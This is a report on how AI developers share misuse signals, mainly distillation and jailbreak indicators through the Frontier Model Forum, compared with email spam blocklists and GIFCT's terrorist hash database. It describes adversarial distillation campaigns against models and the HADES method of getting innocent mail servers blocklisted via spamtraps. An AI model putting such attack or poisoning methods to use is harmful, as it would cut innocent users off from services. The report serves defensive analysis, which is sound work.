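# Poisoning and Misuse of Shared Misuse Blocklists Among AI Developers

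## What AI developers share about misuse, and how a shared blocklist works

A shared blocklist is a list of signatures of abuse that several organisations contribute to or consult when deciding what to block. Each entry identifies something that a contributor regards as abusive. It might be an internet address that sends spam, the digital fingerprint of a terrorist video, an account identifier, or a pattern of words typed into a chatbot. Email operators use such lists against spam, and social media platforms use one against terrorist images and videos. Since 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI models have exchanged similar information about attacks on their models and the people behind those attacks.

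AI developers share information about misuse partly because an abuser who loses an account at one company can open another elsewhere. Some abusers also use several services at once, so each company sees only its own part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes threat actors who appeared to combine several AI models, including a probably Russian influence operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

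A shared blocklist is useful because several companies can block on the same entries, but this also means that one wrong entry can shut an innocent person out of all of them. Some wrong entries are honest mistakes. Poisoning is deliberately causing false entries, and weaponization is using a list to harm a chosen person, group or competitor, through false or true entries. How exposed AI developers are to either depends on what they share and what the recipients do with it. The companies have published a fair amount about what they share but very little about how recipients use it.

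### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers share information about misuse mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* described a narrow scope, limited to serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber attacks.

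Members may share three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and "data poisoning", which here means corrupting the data a model learns from, not corrupting a blocklist. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share information about suspected actors, their methods, and cyber-threat indicators, which are technical traces that security teams use to recognise an attacker. Capabilities of concern are dangerous abilities of the models themselves, such as helping with weapons development. A jailbreak or an attacker's address could become an entry on a blocklist, but a finding about what a model can do could not.

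The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists nine permitted uses: threat detection, safeguards, monitoring, incident response, vulnerability assessment, model evaluation, safety research, internal safety guidance, and the safe development of models. All nine must serve safety or security. Threat detection includes profiling threat actors, and monitoring includes systems that look for potential misuse, so the published terms seem to allow a member to block a user based on another member's information, but they don't require it. Safe development includes generating synthetic data for fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model. A shared jailbreak may therefore end up in a model's training data, where it would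 be harder to remove than an entry on a blocklist.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It did not give the number of items exchanged. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. The Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

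All of this describes information passing between safety and security teams. None of the Forum's three documents describes a common blocklist that acts automatically, or explains how a recipient checks an item, how a contributor withdraws one, or how a blocked user might appeal. The agreement itself is not public. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, complained that without the text, an outsider cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it. Later titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which run to the end of July 2026, concern biological tools, multilingual testing and the security of AI agents. The Forum's accounts of the agreement report no mistaken or poisoned items, but the exchange is confidential, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

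In its May brief, the Forum distinguished voluntary sharing from formal incident reports to a government. It argued that near-misses, false positives and other signals too weak for a formal report may still matter for safety and generally belong in the voluntary channel. That is sensible advice for analysts who weigh each item, but it means the channel carries uncertain material by design. A recipient that fed this material straight into a blocking system would be treating hunches as confirmed misuse.

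It is also legally unclear what the six members may share, because they are competitors. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission are now revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000 according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

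Other channels exist or are planned. Anthropic also belongs to GIFCT, the industry body behind the shared database of terrorist content. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group around the chipmaker Nvidia, has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from fraud to surveillance and influence operations, Anthropic said it had passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

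### Sharing signals about distillation

The clearest public evidence that AI companies share traces of particular users concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In adversarial distillation, an outsider distils a rival's model without permission, usually breaching the terms of service.

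In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting the capabilities of its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and confirmed the link. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, but did not specify what the indicators contained or how the recipients would use them.

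Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts. People disagree about whether the companies were protecting the public or their market.

A later case shows more clearly how uncertain such information can be. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in the first week of July 2026. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a suspicious pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI shared information about the incident with the Forum, among others.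 It blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but offered no technical evidence for this, and said it could not tell whether all the activity was related. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it shared account identifiers. If it did, a recipient that copied all 15,000 into its own blocklist would have listed accounts whose connection to the operation was uncertain, probably without knowing that.

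The US government wants more of this exchange. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese developers. They advised AI companies to correlate activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the intermediaries that resell access to several models. The distillers spread their requests over many providers so that no single one sees the whole campaign, which is a good argument for pooling information. But the agencies' suggested warning signs include new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic, and a start-up on a deadline could show both.

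The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reviews the common distillation methods and notes that each also has benign uses, which makes detection a significant technical problem. People ask models to criticise a chain of reasoning, grade answers and explain the grades, or generate practice data, and most of them are not copying the model.

### The stages of an entry

An entry on any kind of shared blocklist goes through the same eight stages. There is more public information about how AI developers handle the early stages than the later ones.

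| Stage | What happens | What AI developers have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A contributor notices abuse on its own service | Anthropic's signs of distillation: volume, repetition, coordinated timing, common payment methods |
| Create a signature | The contributor picks out features by which others can recognise the abuse | General examples, such as jailbreaks and cyber-threat indicators; no common format |
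| Submit | The contributor sends the entry to the list or its operator | The Forum's voluntary agreement, without its text |
| Admit | Someone decides whether the entry belongs on the list | The Forum's three categories; no standard of proof |
| Distribute | The entry reaches the recipients | A confidential channel among six companies, with plans to add others |
| Match | A recipient compares its own traffic with the entry | No account of how recipients match shared items |
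| Act | The recipient blocks, limits, reviews or merely watches the user | The Forum's nine permitted uses; no rule that ties a match to an action |
| Correct | Someone amends or deletes the entry and informs every recipient | No procedure |

Much of what goes wrong later begins in the second stage. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt in which the distillers asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. Thousands of honest analysts might write something similar. Anthropic explained that it recognized the campaign because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow capability.

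A contributor could turn that observation into an entry by listing the wording of the prompt, which would catch the distillers wherever they went but also many analysts. Listing the accounts is more precise, but the entry goes stale quickly because the reselling networks behind these campaigns replace each account they lose. The contributor could also list an internet address or a payment method, which outlasts any single account but may be shared with other people. None of these entries preserves the pattern that made the contributor suspicious, so a recipient who sees a conversation match one line of text knows far less than the contributor did.

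The Forum has warned about the related problem of information that becomes noise because it arrives without context. A bare blocklist entry has almost no context. But context takes time to read, and an automatic list is meant to work without anyone reading it.

At the action stage, the recipient has options besides blocking the user. It can refuse a request, close an account, slow it down, demand identification, or pass the case to a human reviewer. For suspected distillers, the three US agencies recommended altering the model's responses slightly so that the copied material is worth less. This may work well against a real distiller, who does not learn that the company has noticed. But an innocent user would also be unaware of being flagged, and would receive worse answers with no refusal to complain about, so they would never start the correction stage.

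### False entries, false matches and wrong actions

An innocent user can lose access in three quite different ways, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

A false entry lists something that should not be on the blocklist. For example, a developer's security team might see a university group asking a model to grade thousands of answers and explain its marks, mistake the group for distillers, and submit its accounts. Every recipient that trusts the entry then repeats the mistake, even if its own matching is accurate. A poisoned entry has the same effect but is submitted deliberately. The remedy is to delete the entry and make sure every recipient deletes its copy.

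In a false match, the entry is correct, but the matching method treats an innocent item as equivalent to it, such as an analyst's prompt that resembles the distillers' template. Deleting the entry would let the real distillers back in, so the recipient has to make its comparison stricter or require further signs of misuse before it reacts. It may not need to tell the contributor anything.

The third error occurs when the entry is accurate and the match is correct, but the recipient responds in the wrong way. Anthropic described one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with the requests of unrelated customers. An entry for that network's address would be accurate, and every request from the address would match it correctly, but a recipient that blocked them all would cut off people who had distilled nothing. This is collateral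 blocking, in which innocent users are blocked because they share an address, account or pattern with an abuser. Customers of an unauthorised reseller may be breaking the terms of service themselves, but colleagues who share an office connection with an abuser would not be. Similarly, a security researcher who pastes a known jailbreak into a chatbot to ask how it works would match an entry correctly, but a ban would be the wrong response. In these cases the recipient has to change its response, because the list is correct.

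The user sees a refusal or a closed account whichever of these errors occurs, and the recipient may not know which one it has made until someone checks the contributor's original evidence.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because abuse is usually rare, a matcher with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and that a matcher catches 90 percent of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 abusive ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 others, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct.

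In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are abusive, *c* the share of abuse that the matcher catches and *w* the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Catching more abuse barely improves the share of flags that are correct. A matcher that caught all 100 abusive conversations would still be right in only about 9 flags out of 100. Reducing wrong flags helps much more. If the matcher wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of harmless conversations instead of 0.1 percent, about 47 flags in 100 would be correct. The frequency of abuse also matters a lot. If 1 conversation in 100 were abusive, the original matcher would be right about 90 times in 100. A company may therefore get good results when it applies a signature to traffic that already looks suspicious, and poor results when it applies the same signature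 to everybody.

The 0.1 percent false-positive rate is realistic. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the classifier Anthropic uses to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a rate below that. A safeguard classifier of this kind is a model that judges whether a prompt or an output breaks the developer's rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. 许 also reports that Anthropic admits to mistakenly blocking a very small proportion of requests. Since 24 September 2026, it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate under 0.1 percent, so customers pay even when such a safeguard blocks them by mistake. These figures describe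 one company's classifier on its own traffic, whereas a shared blocklist entry would have to work on the traffic of companies whose users its contributor has never seen.

The rate of wrong flags is higher when counted by account than by conversation. A user who holds 1,000 innocent conversations, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong flag, has a 63 percent chance of at least one if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the same person tends to write similar prompts. Wrong flags will therefore fall mostly on a few people whose ordinary work resembles abuse, while most users never get one.

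Whether 8 correct flags in 100 is good enough depends on how a company uses them. Reviewers could read the 1,090 flagged conversations and keep the 90 correct ones, which is tedious but possible. If the company instead closed accounts automatically, and every conversation came from a different person, it would shut out about eleven innocent users for each abuser. A contributor that added every flag to the shared blocklist without review would send its partners false entries in the same proportion.

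## How innocent senders get onto email spam blocklists

Email operators have used shared blocklists since the first public one appeared in 1997, and outsiders can study these lists much more easily than the AI developers' confidential exchange. Anyone can look up an address on a public spam blocklist, and rejection notices often name the list that blocked the mail. Lewis and Sergeant (2012) put the number of public lists at more than 700 in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (RFC 6471), which sets out guidelines that the Anti-Spam Research Group agreed on for people who run or use such lists.

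### How a mail server consults a list

List operators usually publish their entries through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical (IP) addresses. Most entries are the IP addresses of servers that send mail, though some lists contain domain names instead.

A receiving mail server can see the sending server's IP address before any of the message's text arrives. To check that address against a blocklist, it reverses the address's four numbers, adds the blocklist's name, and looks up the result as though it were the name of a website. The lookup for 192.0.2.25 would begin with 25.2.0.192. If the address is not on the list, the lookup fails as it would for any name that does not exist. If it is on the list, the lookup returns a dummy address starting with 127, whose last number indicates the kind of entry. Spamhaus runs the most widely used spam blocklists.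 Its *Frequently asked questions* gives 2 as the number for a suspected source of spam, 4 for a machine infected with malware, and 10 or 11 for an address that should not be delivering mail directly.

The lookup typically takes milliseconds and saves the receiving server from scanning the message, so the server can refuse mail whose contents no person or program has examined. The sender then gets a bounce notice, which may be the first sign that anything is wrong.

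Recipients can count a blocklist match as one factor in a score, along with the wording of the message and other signs of spam, but many block whatever matches. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues surveyed 65 network operators for *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020) and found that 85 percent used blocklists and 59 percent used them to block traffic directly.

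### Where operators get their evidence

In *HADES Attack*, a 2025 network security conference paper, Li, Lu and colleagues examined 29 email blocklist providers by reading their websites and public reports. They found that providers gather evidence in three main ways.

The most important source of listings is the decoy address, or spamtrap. It looks like an ordinary email address, but it belongs to the list operator and nobody uses it for correspondence. Operators put decoys where spammers will collect them and ordinary people are unlikely to see them. Since nobody should have a reason to write to a decoy, the operator treats any server that sends mail to one as a probable source of spam. Some decoys are new addresses, while others are expired addresses that once belonged to real people. Mail to an expired address is weaker evidence, because its former owner may have signed up for a newsletter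 that is still going out.

Some operators also run relay servers. Customers route their incoming mail through these servers, which filter out spam and pass on the rest. In return, the operator sees who is sending spam to real businesses.

The third source is data from partner organisations, such as email logs and threat intelligence. This source is the closest to what AI developers are doing, because the list operator relies on someone else's observations of abuse. A list may draw on several sources. For example, Spamhaus says it finds infected machines by watching traffic at both decoys and working mail servers.

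Operators generally keep their exact rules private, including how many messages to a decoy will get a sender listed. They also interpret these messages differently. Li and colleagues report that operators regard the senders as spammers with high confidence, whereas Spamhaus' *Deliverability 101*, a guide for organisations that send bulk mail, treats such a message as a sign of poor data hygiene or a faulty sign-up process. A message to a decoy might therefore come from a criminal or from a charity with an old mailing list.

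### Honest mistakes and mixed senders

Sometimes the sender has just mistyped an address. Li and colleagues worked with Coremail, a Chinese email provider that serves more than 20,000 organisations, to study 15 months of its delivery records. In that time, Coremail's customers sent 64,785 emails to addresses that the researchers had identified as Spamhaus decoys. The most common of these addresses were misspellings of ordinary ones.

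On 6 February 2023, customers sent 1,690 emails to these decoys. The same day, other mail servers rejected 476,108 emails because Coremail's servers were on Spamhaus lists, about 25 times the daily average of 18,847. Li and colleagues attribute the surge to the misdirected messages. They could not see Spamhaus's records, so some genuine spam from Coremail may also have contributed. Most of the customers whose mail bounced had presumably never written to a decoy. They suffered collateral blocking because they shared servers with customers who had.

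Large email providers are especially likely to end up on blocklists because they send legitimate mail and spam from the same machines. Spammers open free accounts or steal the passwords of existing ones. A provider can also look like a spammer when its customers forward all their mail, including spam, to an account elsewhere. Users also contribute by marking newsletters they once asked for as spam.

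Rossow, Czerwinski and colleagues looked for innocent senders on four blocklists in *Detecting Gray in Black and White*. They compared the blocklists with an allowlist, a list of senders whose mail a recipient has decided to accept. A large anti-spam company maintained the allowlist, which had about 12,000 entries. Over 20 days in August 2009, an average of 750 entries, or 6.3 percent, were also on at least one of the blocklists.

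To see how much this mattered in practice, Rossow and colleagues counted lookups at a copy of one blocklist. Of about 18 million lookups a day, 2,855 were for an address on both kinds of list, or roughly one in 6,300.

That figure does not measure the share of innocent mail that recipients rejected. Many of the addresses on both lists did send mostly spam, so the allowlist was wrong about them. On the other hand, a small business that ran its own mail server and appeared on no allowlist would not have been counted, even if a blocklist had named it wrongly. Rossow and colleagues also tried to sort the addresses automatically, using clues such as domain names and the other lists the addresses appeared on. They concluded that nobody could do this reasonably without expert knowledge of the individual senders.

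### Addresses that belong to more than one person

An IP address does not reliably identify one person. Network address translation lets many devices or households share one public address, so a blocklist entry for one abuser can affect everyone else using it. With dynamic addressing, an internet provider may give the abuser's address to another customer the next day, and the entry can then affect that customer.

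Ramanathan and colleagues describe a user who had to solve puzzles to prove they were human whenever they visited a website protected by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many sites. Another user behind the same IP address had been running a spam campaign, and the address was on many blocklists. Cloudflare advised people in this position to get a new address, which may be expensive or impossible.

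To estimate how common this is, Ramanathan and colleagues followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020. The lists covered spam and other abuse, such as malware and attempts to overwhelm websites. To find addresses that several people used at once, the researchers looked for multiple users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent at the same address. To find addresses that pass from person to person, they used records from measuring devices whose addresses changed about once a day.

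About 60 percent of the blocklists contained at least one address that several people were using at once, and about 53 percent contained at least one that changed hands frequently. The researchers found 29,700 shared addresses and 22,700 that changed hands frequently, together at most 2.4 percent of the 2.2 million addresses on the lists. However, they could detect such addresses only where people used BitTorrent or had a measuring device nearby. They may also have counted some stable addresses as temporary, because they assumed that the 255 addresses closest to each device's own changed hands in the same way.

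The researchers detected only two active users at 68.5 percent of the shared addresses, but 78 at one of them. Some entries lasted all 44 days of the second observation period and may have lasted longer. On average, entries for frequently changing addresses disappeared within three days, compared with nine days for all entries. Even a three-day entry mostly affects people who had nothing to do with the abuse if the abuser gives up the address after one day.

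Many blocklist users know about the problem. Of the 34 operators who answered Ramanathan and colleagues' questions about address reuse, 76 percent thought blocklists were inaccurate because addresses change, and 56 percent thought they were inaccurate because internet providers share addresses among customers.

### Blocking a whole network

Some operators knowingly list innocent addresses. Lewis and Sergeant explain that an operator who sees abuse from a few addresses may list the entire range around them, on the theory that the rest are behaving the same way or soon will. UCEPROTECT, one of the providers Li and colleagues examined, publishes separate lists of individual addresses, blocks of addresses and autonomous systems, which are the large networks that make up the internet. An autonomous system may belong to a hosting company with thousands of unrelated customers.

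A range entry also pressures the company that owns the network, whether or not the blocklist operator intends this. Innocent customers complain that their mail is bouncing, which gives the company a reason to expel the spammers. The only motive Lewis and Sergeant give for range entries is the prediction of further abuse. They see nothing inherently wrong with broad entries as long as the operator makes the policy clear, since a mail administrator may want it.

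The Spamhaus Policy Blocklist is broader still because it covers address ranges that should not send email directly to other people's servers, such as those that internet providers assign to homes. Home users normally send mail through their provider's server, so a direct delivery often means that a computer has been infected. When Rossow and colleagues measured the list in 2009, it covered 552 million addresses, about an eighth of all possible addresses under IPv4, the system most of the internet then used. It accounted for most of the conflicts they found, with 5.2 percent of their allowlist falling within its ranges.

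Spamhaus warns website owners not to use its Policy Blocklist to keep people out, because it is not a list of spammers and they would block large numbers of legitimate visitors. This would happen even though every entry is right for the list's intended purpose.

### Lists that seem to include everybody

A blocklist can do the most harm after its operator loses interest in it. Lewis and Sergeant report that some operators closed their lists by making them return a "listed" result for every address on the internet, sometimes without warning. They usually did this to force mail administrators to stop using the list and to end the lookup traffic. Popular lists had tens of thousands of users, many of whom were not checking whether the list still worked. Users whose servers rejected every listed sender stopped receiving mail.

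The same thing can happen by accident. If an operator lets the list's domain name expire, the next owner may make every lookup return an ordinary IP address. Many mail servers treat any returned address as a match, even if it doesn't start with 127. Al Iverson, who publishes a website about blocklists, says he received reports of false listings from a list he had already warned was dead.

Recipients can cause the error themselves by misspelling the name of a working list, which sends their lookups to an unrelated domain. Some internet providers also return the address of an advertising page instead of the code for a non-existent name, and a mail server may interpret that address as a listing. Spamhaus returns special error codes to users who send too many lookups or send them through a public DNS service. Spamhaus's *Your email has bounced back from the recipient* warns that a server that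 misreads these codes may treat every message as coming from a listed sender.

A simple test can detect most of these faults. By convention, a working list of IP addresses always includes 127.0.0.2 and never includes 127.0.0.1, neither of which belongs to a real sender on the internet. If a lookup for 127.0.0.1 returns a match, the recipient should stop using the list. The test would not detect a false entry for a single company, and such an entry may go unnoticed for much longer because everyone else's mail still arrives.

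Lewis and Sergeant mention faults in working lists too, including corrupted data, detection rules that misfired badly, and old entries that operators restored by mistake after the problem had been resolved.

### What operators ought to disclose

In RFC 6471, Lewis and Sergeant regard a blocklist entry as the operator's opinion and let the operator choose the criteria for listing, as long as the criteria are public. They even accept "spite listings", in which an operator lists people who have insulted them, if the public criteria include this.

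The firmest requirement is that operators disclose a list's scope and aggressiveness. They must say whether they list addresses for which they have no evidence of abuse and, where relevant, whether they intend recipients to use the entries for scoring or in some other way. A mail administrator can then decide whether to reject mail from listed addresses outright. Operators should also publish their criteria for adding and removing entries, and must follow them.

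Lewis and Sergeant also recommend that operators record the reason for each entry and publish it where they can. Operators may withhold details that would help spammers, such as the location of a decoy. This is reasonable, but a sender listed because of a decoy may be unable to see the most important evidence. The document is guidance that reflects the consensus of a research group, and operators do not have to follow it.

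### The HADES experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could deliberately get an innocent mail server blocklisted. They called this the HADES attack, and it cuts the victim off from other mail servers. They rented cloud servers, set up email services on domains they controlled, and sent harmless messages to the decoys, relays and partners from which list operators collect evidence. The messages included an explanation of the research.

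The researchers' servers nevertheless appeared on the lists of 14 of the 29 providers. Decoys led to entries at 13 providers, relay servers at six and partners' systems at two, with some overlap. The quickest entries, including those at Spamhaus, took three minutes, and the slowest took 24 hours. These are averages from three rounds of tests, each with a new address and domain. Most entries stayed in place for at least a week.

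Domain names usually took longer to get listed than IP addresses, but three providers (Spamhaus, Surbl and Junkemailfilter) listed domains that the researchers had forged. Email authentication methods let a recipient check whether a server has permission to send mail for a domain, and the providers listed the domains even though the test messages failed these checks. The researchers owned all the forged domains, but the result suggests that an attacker could damage a company's reputation without involving its servers.

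Blocklist providers can protect well-known senders with allowlists, but only four of the 29 providers published theirs, and none of the five most popular did. Li and colleagues therefore tested the allowlists' coverage indirectly. They collected 50,987 servers that had sent mail for popular domains from Coremail's records, and checked every 12 hours for two months whether each was on a blocklist. During that time, 39,201 of them (76.88 percent) appeared on at least one. A provider presumably doesn't block servers on its own allowlist, so most of these servers were missing from at least one provider's allowlist.

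Servers at popular email services do send some spam, so some of the listings behind the 76.88 percent may have been justified, and the figure is not an error rate. It also combines lists of very different importance. Spamhaus alone listed 17.31 percent of the servers, while an appearance on a list that hardly anyone uses would do little damage. One provider's entry also doesn't show whether another provider has the same server on its allowlist.

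The most important limit on Li and colleagues' findings is that, for ethical reasons, they tested only their own servers and domains. Their servers were new and lacked the reputation and normal traffic of an established email provider. The researchers argue that age makes little difference, since so many prominent servers had already been on blocklists, but they did not test this. A large provider might also spread its mail across so many servers that having a few blocklisted would hardly matter, though about half of the popular domains in the study used fewer than 20.

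The researchers also did not know the providers' exact rules, so they may have missed other weaknesses. They chose not to identify every provider's decoys, again for ethical reasons. The 15 providers whose lists never included the test servers may therefore still be vulnerable. Li and colleagues report no case of an attacker using the method against a real company, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it happens.

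### When someone else causes the evidence

In most of the experiment, the operators' evidence was genuine. The test server did send a message to the decoy, and the operator recorded the correct address, so anyone who checked the operator's logs would have confirmed the entry. But the evidence would be misleading if an outsider had caused an innocent company's server to send that message. This can be called induced evidence, meaning a true record of behaviour that someone else brought about to incriminate the victim.

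Decoys are vulnerable to this because their operators assume that whoever runs a sending server also chose the recipients. Nobody has a good reason to write to a decoy, so the operator infers that whoever runs the server must have harvested or guessed the address and is probably a spammer. But at an email provider, the customers choose the recipients, and the provider cannot recognise a decoy because decoys only work if they look like normal addresses. The same reasoning failed without an attacker in the Coremail incident of February 2023.

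Induced evidence is harder to deal with than a false report. If a contributor invents an incident, the operator can ask for the original message and may discover that it doesn't exist. With induced evidence, the victim's server really did send the message, and the operator's own system received it, so the operator doesn't have to trust a contributor. Rechecking the entry against the same log would only make the operator more confident in it.

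Agreement between lists is also weak evidence against a sender. The researchers' servers appeared on 14 providers' lists, and a recipient who consulted several of them might have taken this for independent confirmation. Each provider had its own evidence, but the same people had caused the behaviour that all of them observed. Anyone who requires several independent contributors to support an entry has to consider who caused the behaviour as well as who observed it.

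A message's contents might help show whether it is spam, since spam usually advertises something or tries to deceive the reader. The providers that listed the test servers either did not examine the contents or listed the servers despite the harmless text. Li and colleagues propose sampling the contents as one of several countermeasures, though it would take more work than recording an address.

The forged domains are a simpler problem. Their owners had not sent the messages in any sense, so the evidence against them was false, and existing authentication checks could have exposed the forgery.

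### How the providers responded

Li and colleagues reported the weakness to all 14 affected providers, and five acknowledged it. Spfbl promised to fix it. Spamcop and Mailspike confirmed the problem but said the cost made it difficult to defend against. Gbudb and Surbl recognised the potential harm but said it did not affect them significantly, even though both had listed the test servers or domains.

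The other nine, including Spamhaus, had not replied when the researchers published their paper. Over 90 percent of the blocklist users in the study relied on Spamhaus's lists. Providers that didn't reply may still have acted, and some may have changed their systems since.

Li and colleagues suggest that some blocklist providers have little incentive to act because they see themselves as suppliers of information and think the recipient decides whether to reject mail. Lewis and Sergeant similarly argue that the mail administrator chooses to use the list and must deal with the consequences. But Li and colleagues report that most email providers lack the resources to build their own blocklists. Email providers also can't inspect the secret decoys behind an entry, so the people formally responsible for blocking a sender often can't check whether the sender deserved it.

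## How the terrorist-content hash database admits and reviews entries

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs the shared hash database of terrorist content. The companies that use the database also write its entries, and each can tell the others when it disagrees with one. Most spam blocklist operators, by contrast, gather their own evidence and keep it secret. GIFCT does not store the images and videos behind its members' entries, so it depends on those members to find mistakes.

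The database dates from 2016, a year before Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT. In March 2019 a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and later that year GIFCT announced that it would become an independent organisation. Meta, Facebook's parent company, managed the database until 2022. When GIFCT took over, it required every company with access to sign a new agreement (GIFCT, 2022). Five of the 14 companies that had access in July 2021 had never joined GIFCT, and it ended their access.

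A company that wants to join GIFCT must publicly prohibit terrorist activity on its service, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. In 2022 GIFCT began checking each year that existing members still met these conditions. The checks make it harder for a malicious contributor to join, but they don't test the hashes that an accepted member submits.

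### How a hash enters the database

Suppose a video platform finds an Islamic State recruitment film. It runs the film through an algorithm that computes a hash, a code that represents the film's contents. It then shares the hash without the film or any information about the user who uploaded it. According to GIFCT, the database accepts cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file, and perceptual hashes, which also match similar-looking copies.

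The company also labels the hash and declares that the film fits GIFCT's taxonomy, its rules for what belongs in the database. Other members can then use the hash, even if no second company has watched the film. GIFCT can't check the declaration because it has only the hash.

When someone uploads the film to another company's platform, that company hashes the upload and checks the database for a match. In the process illustrated in GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, a matching upload goes to a human reviewer. If the reviewer confirms the match, the company acts under its own policies.

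GIFCT has stressed for years that adding a hash does not directly or automatically trigger action on another member's platform. This is its main reply to critics who fear that one company's judgment will get material removed everywhere. The database does not contain any instruction to delete material, but GIFCT also says it does not dictate how members use hashes, so each company decides whether to have a person review a match before removing the upload.

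In 2019, Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism’s ‘Transparency Report’ Raises More Questions* called on GIFCT to make members disclose whether they remove matches to shared hashes automatically or send them for review. GIFCT's current criteria require members to publish their overall number of takedowns, which does not show how many began with a shared hash or how many a person reviewed.

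### What belongs in the database

The taxonomy originally covered only images and videos produced by organisations on a United Nations sanctions list that targets al-Qaida and Islamic State. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT added material that attackers produce, such as live streams of their violence. It later added attackers' manifestos, the branded publications of violent groups, and web addresses that lead to qualifying material.

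Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), material from a group that is not on the UN list can also qualify if it meets four conditions. The producer must not be a government body, and the material must carry a recognisable sign of affiliation, such as a logo or slogan. Hatred of people with a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, must be a core belief of the group. The material itself must call for violence. GIFCT worked with outside experts to choose manifestos and publications, so more than one organisation had considered them before they entered the database.

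Most of these rules concern who made the material. The database can include an attacker's own video of a shooting but not a witness's video of the same shooting. The rules therefore keep a good deal of journalism and ordinary comment out of the database. They don't protect a journalist who includes ten seconds of the attacker's video in a news report, because a hash describes the picture and not who is showing it.

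Members also describe the material with behavioural labels, of which there are four:

- **Imminent credible threat** means a public threat of specific, imminent violence against civilians or civilian infrastructure.
- **Graphic violence against defenseless people** covers murder, torture, rape and similar acts against prisoners or other non-combatants.
- **Recruitment and instruction** covers attempts to recruit followers or guide their operations.
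- **Glorification of terrorist acts** covers material that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact".

Glorification depends most on context. A reviewer can usually recognise an execution without knowing who posted it, but needs to know much more to tell whether a song or a portrait of a dead fighter praises an attack. In 2019, glorification accounted for 85.5 percent of the database. Just Security objected that words such as "praise" and "condone" are so imprecise that they would almost inevitably catch news reporting and general expressions of sympathy.

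At the end of 2025, about 92 percent of hashes had a behavioural label, and 75.62 percent of the labels were for glorification. The rules about producers narrow this category by excluding ordinary users' sympathetic posts. Still, reviewers are most likely to disagree about what counts as glorification, and GIFCT acknowledges that experts within a single company don't always choose the same label.

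### The database at the end of 2025

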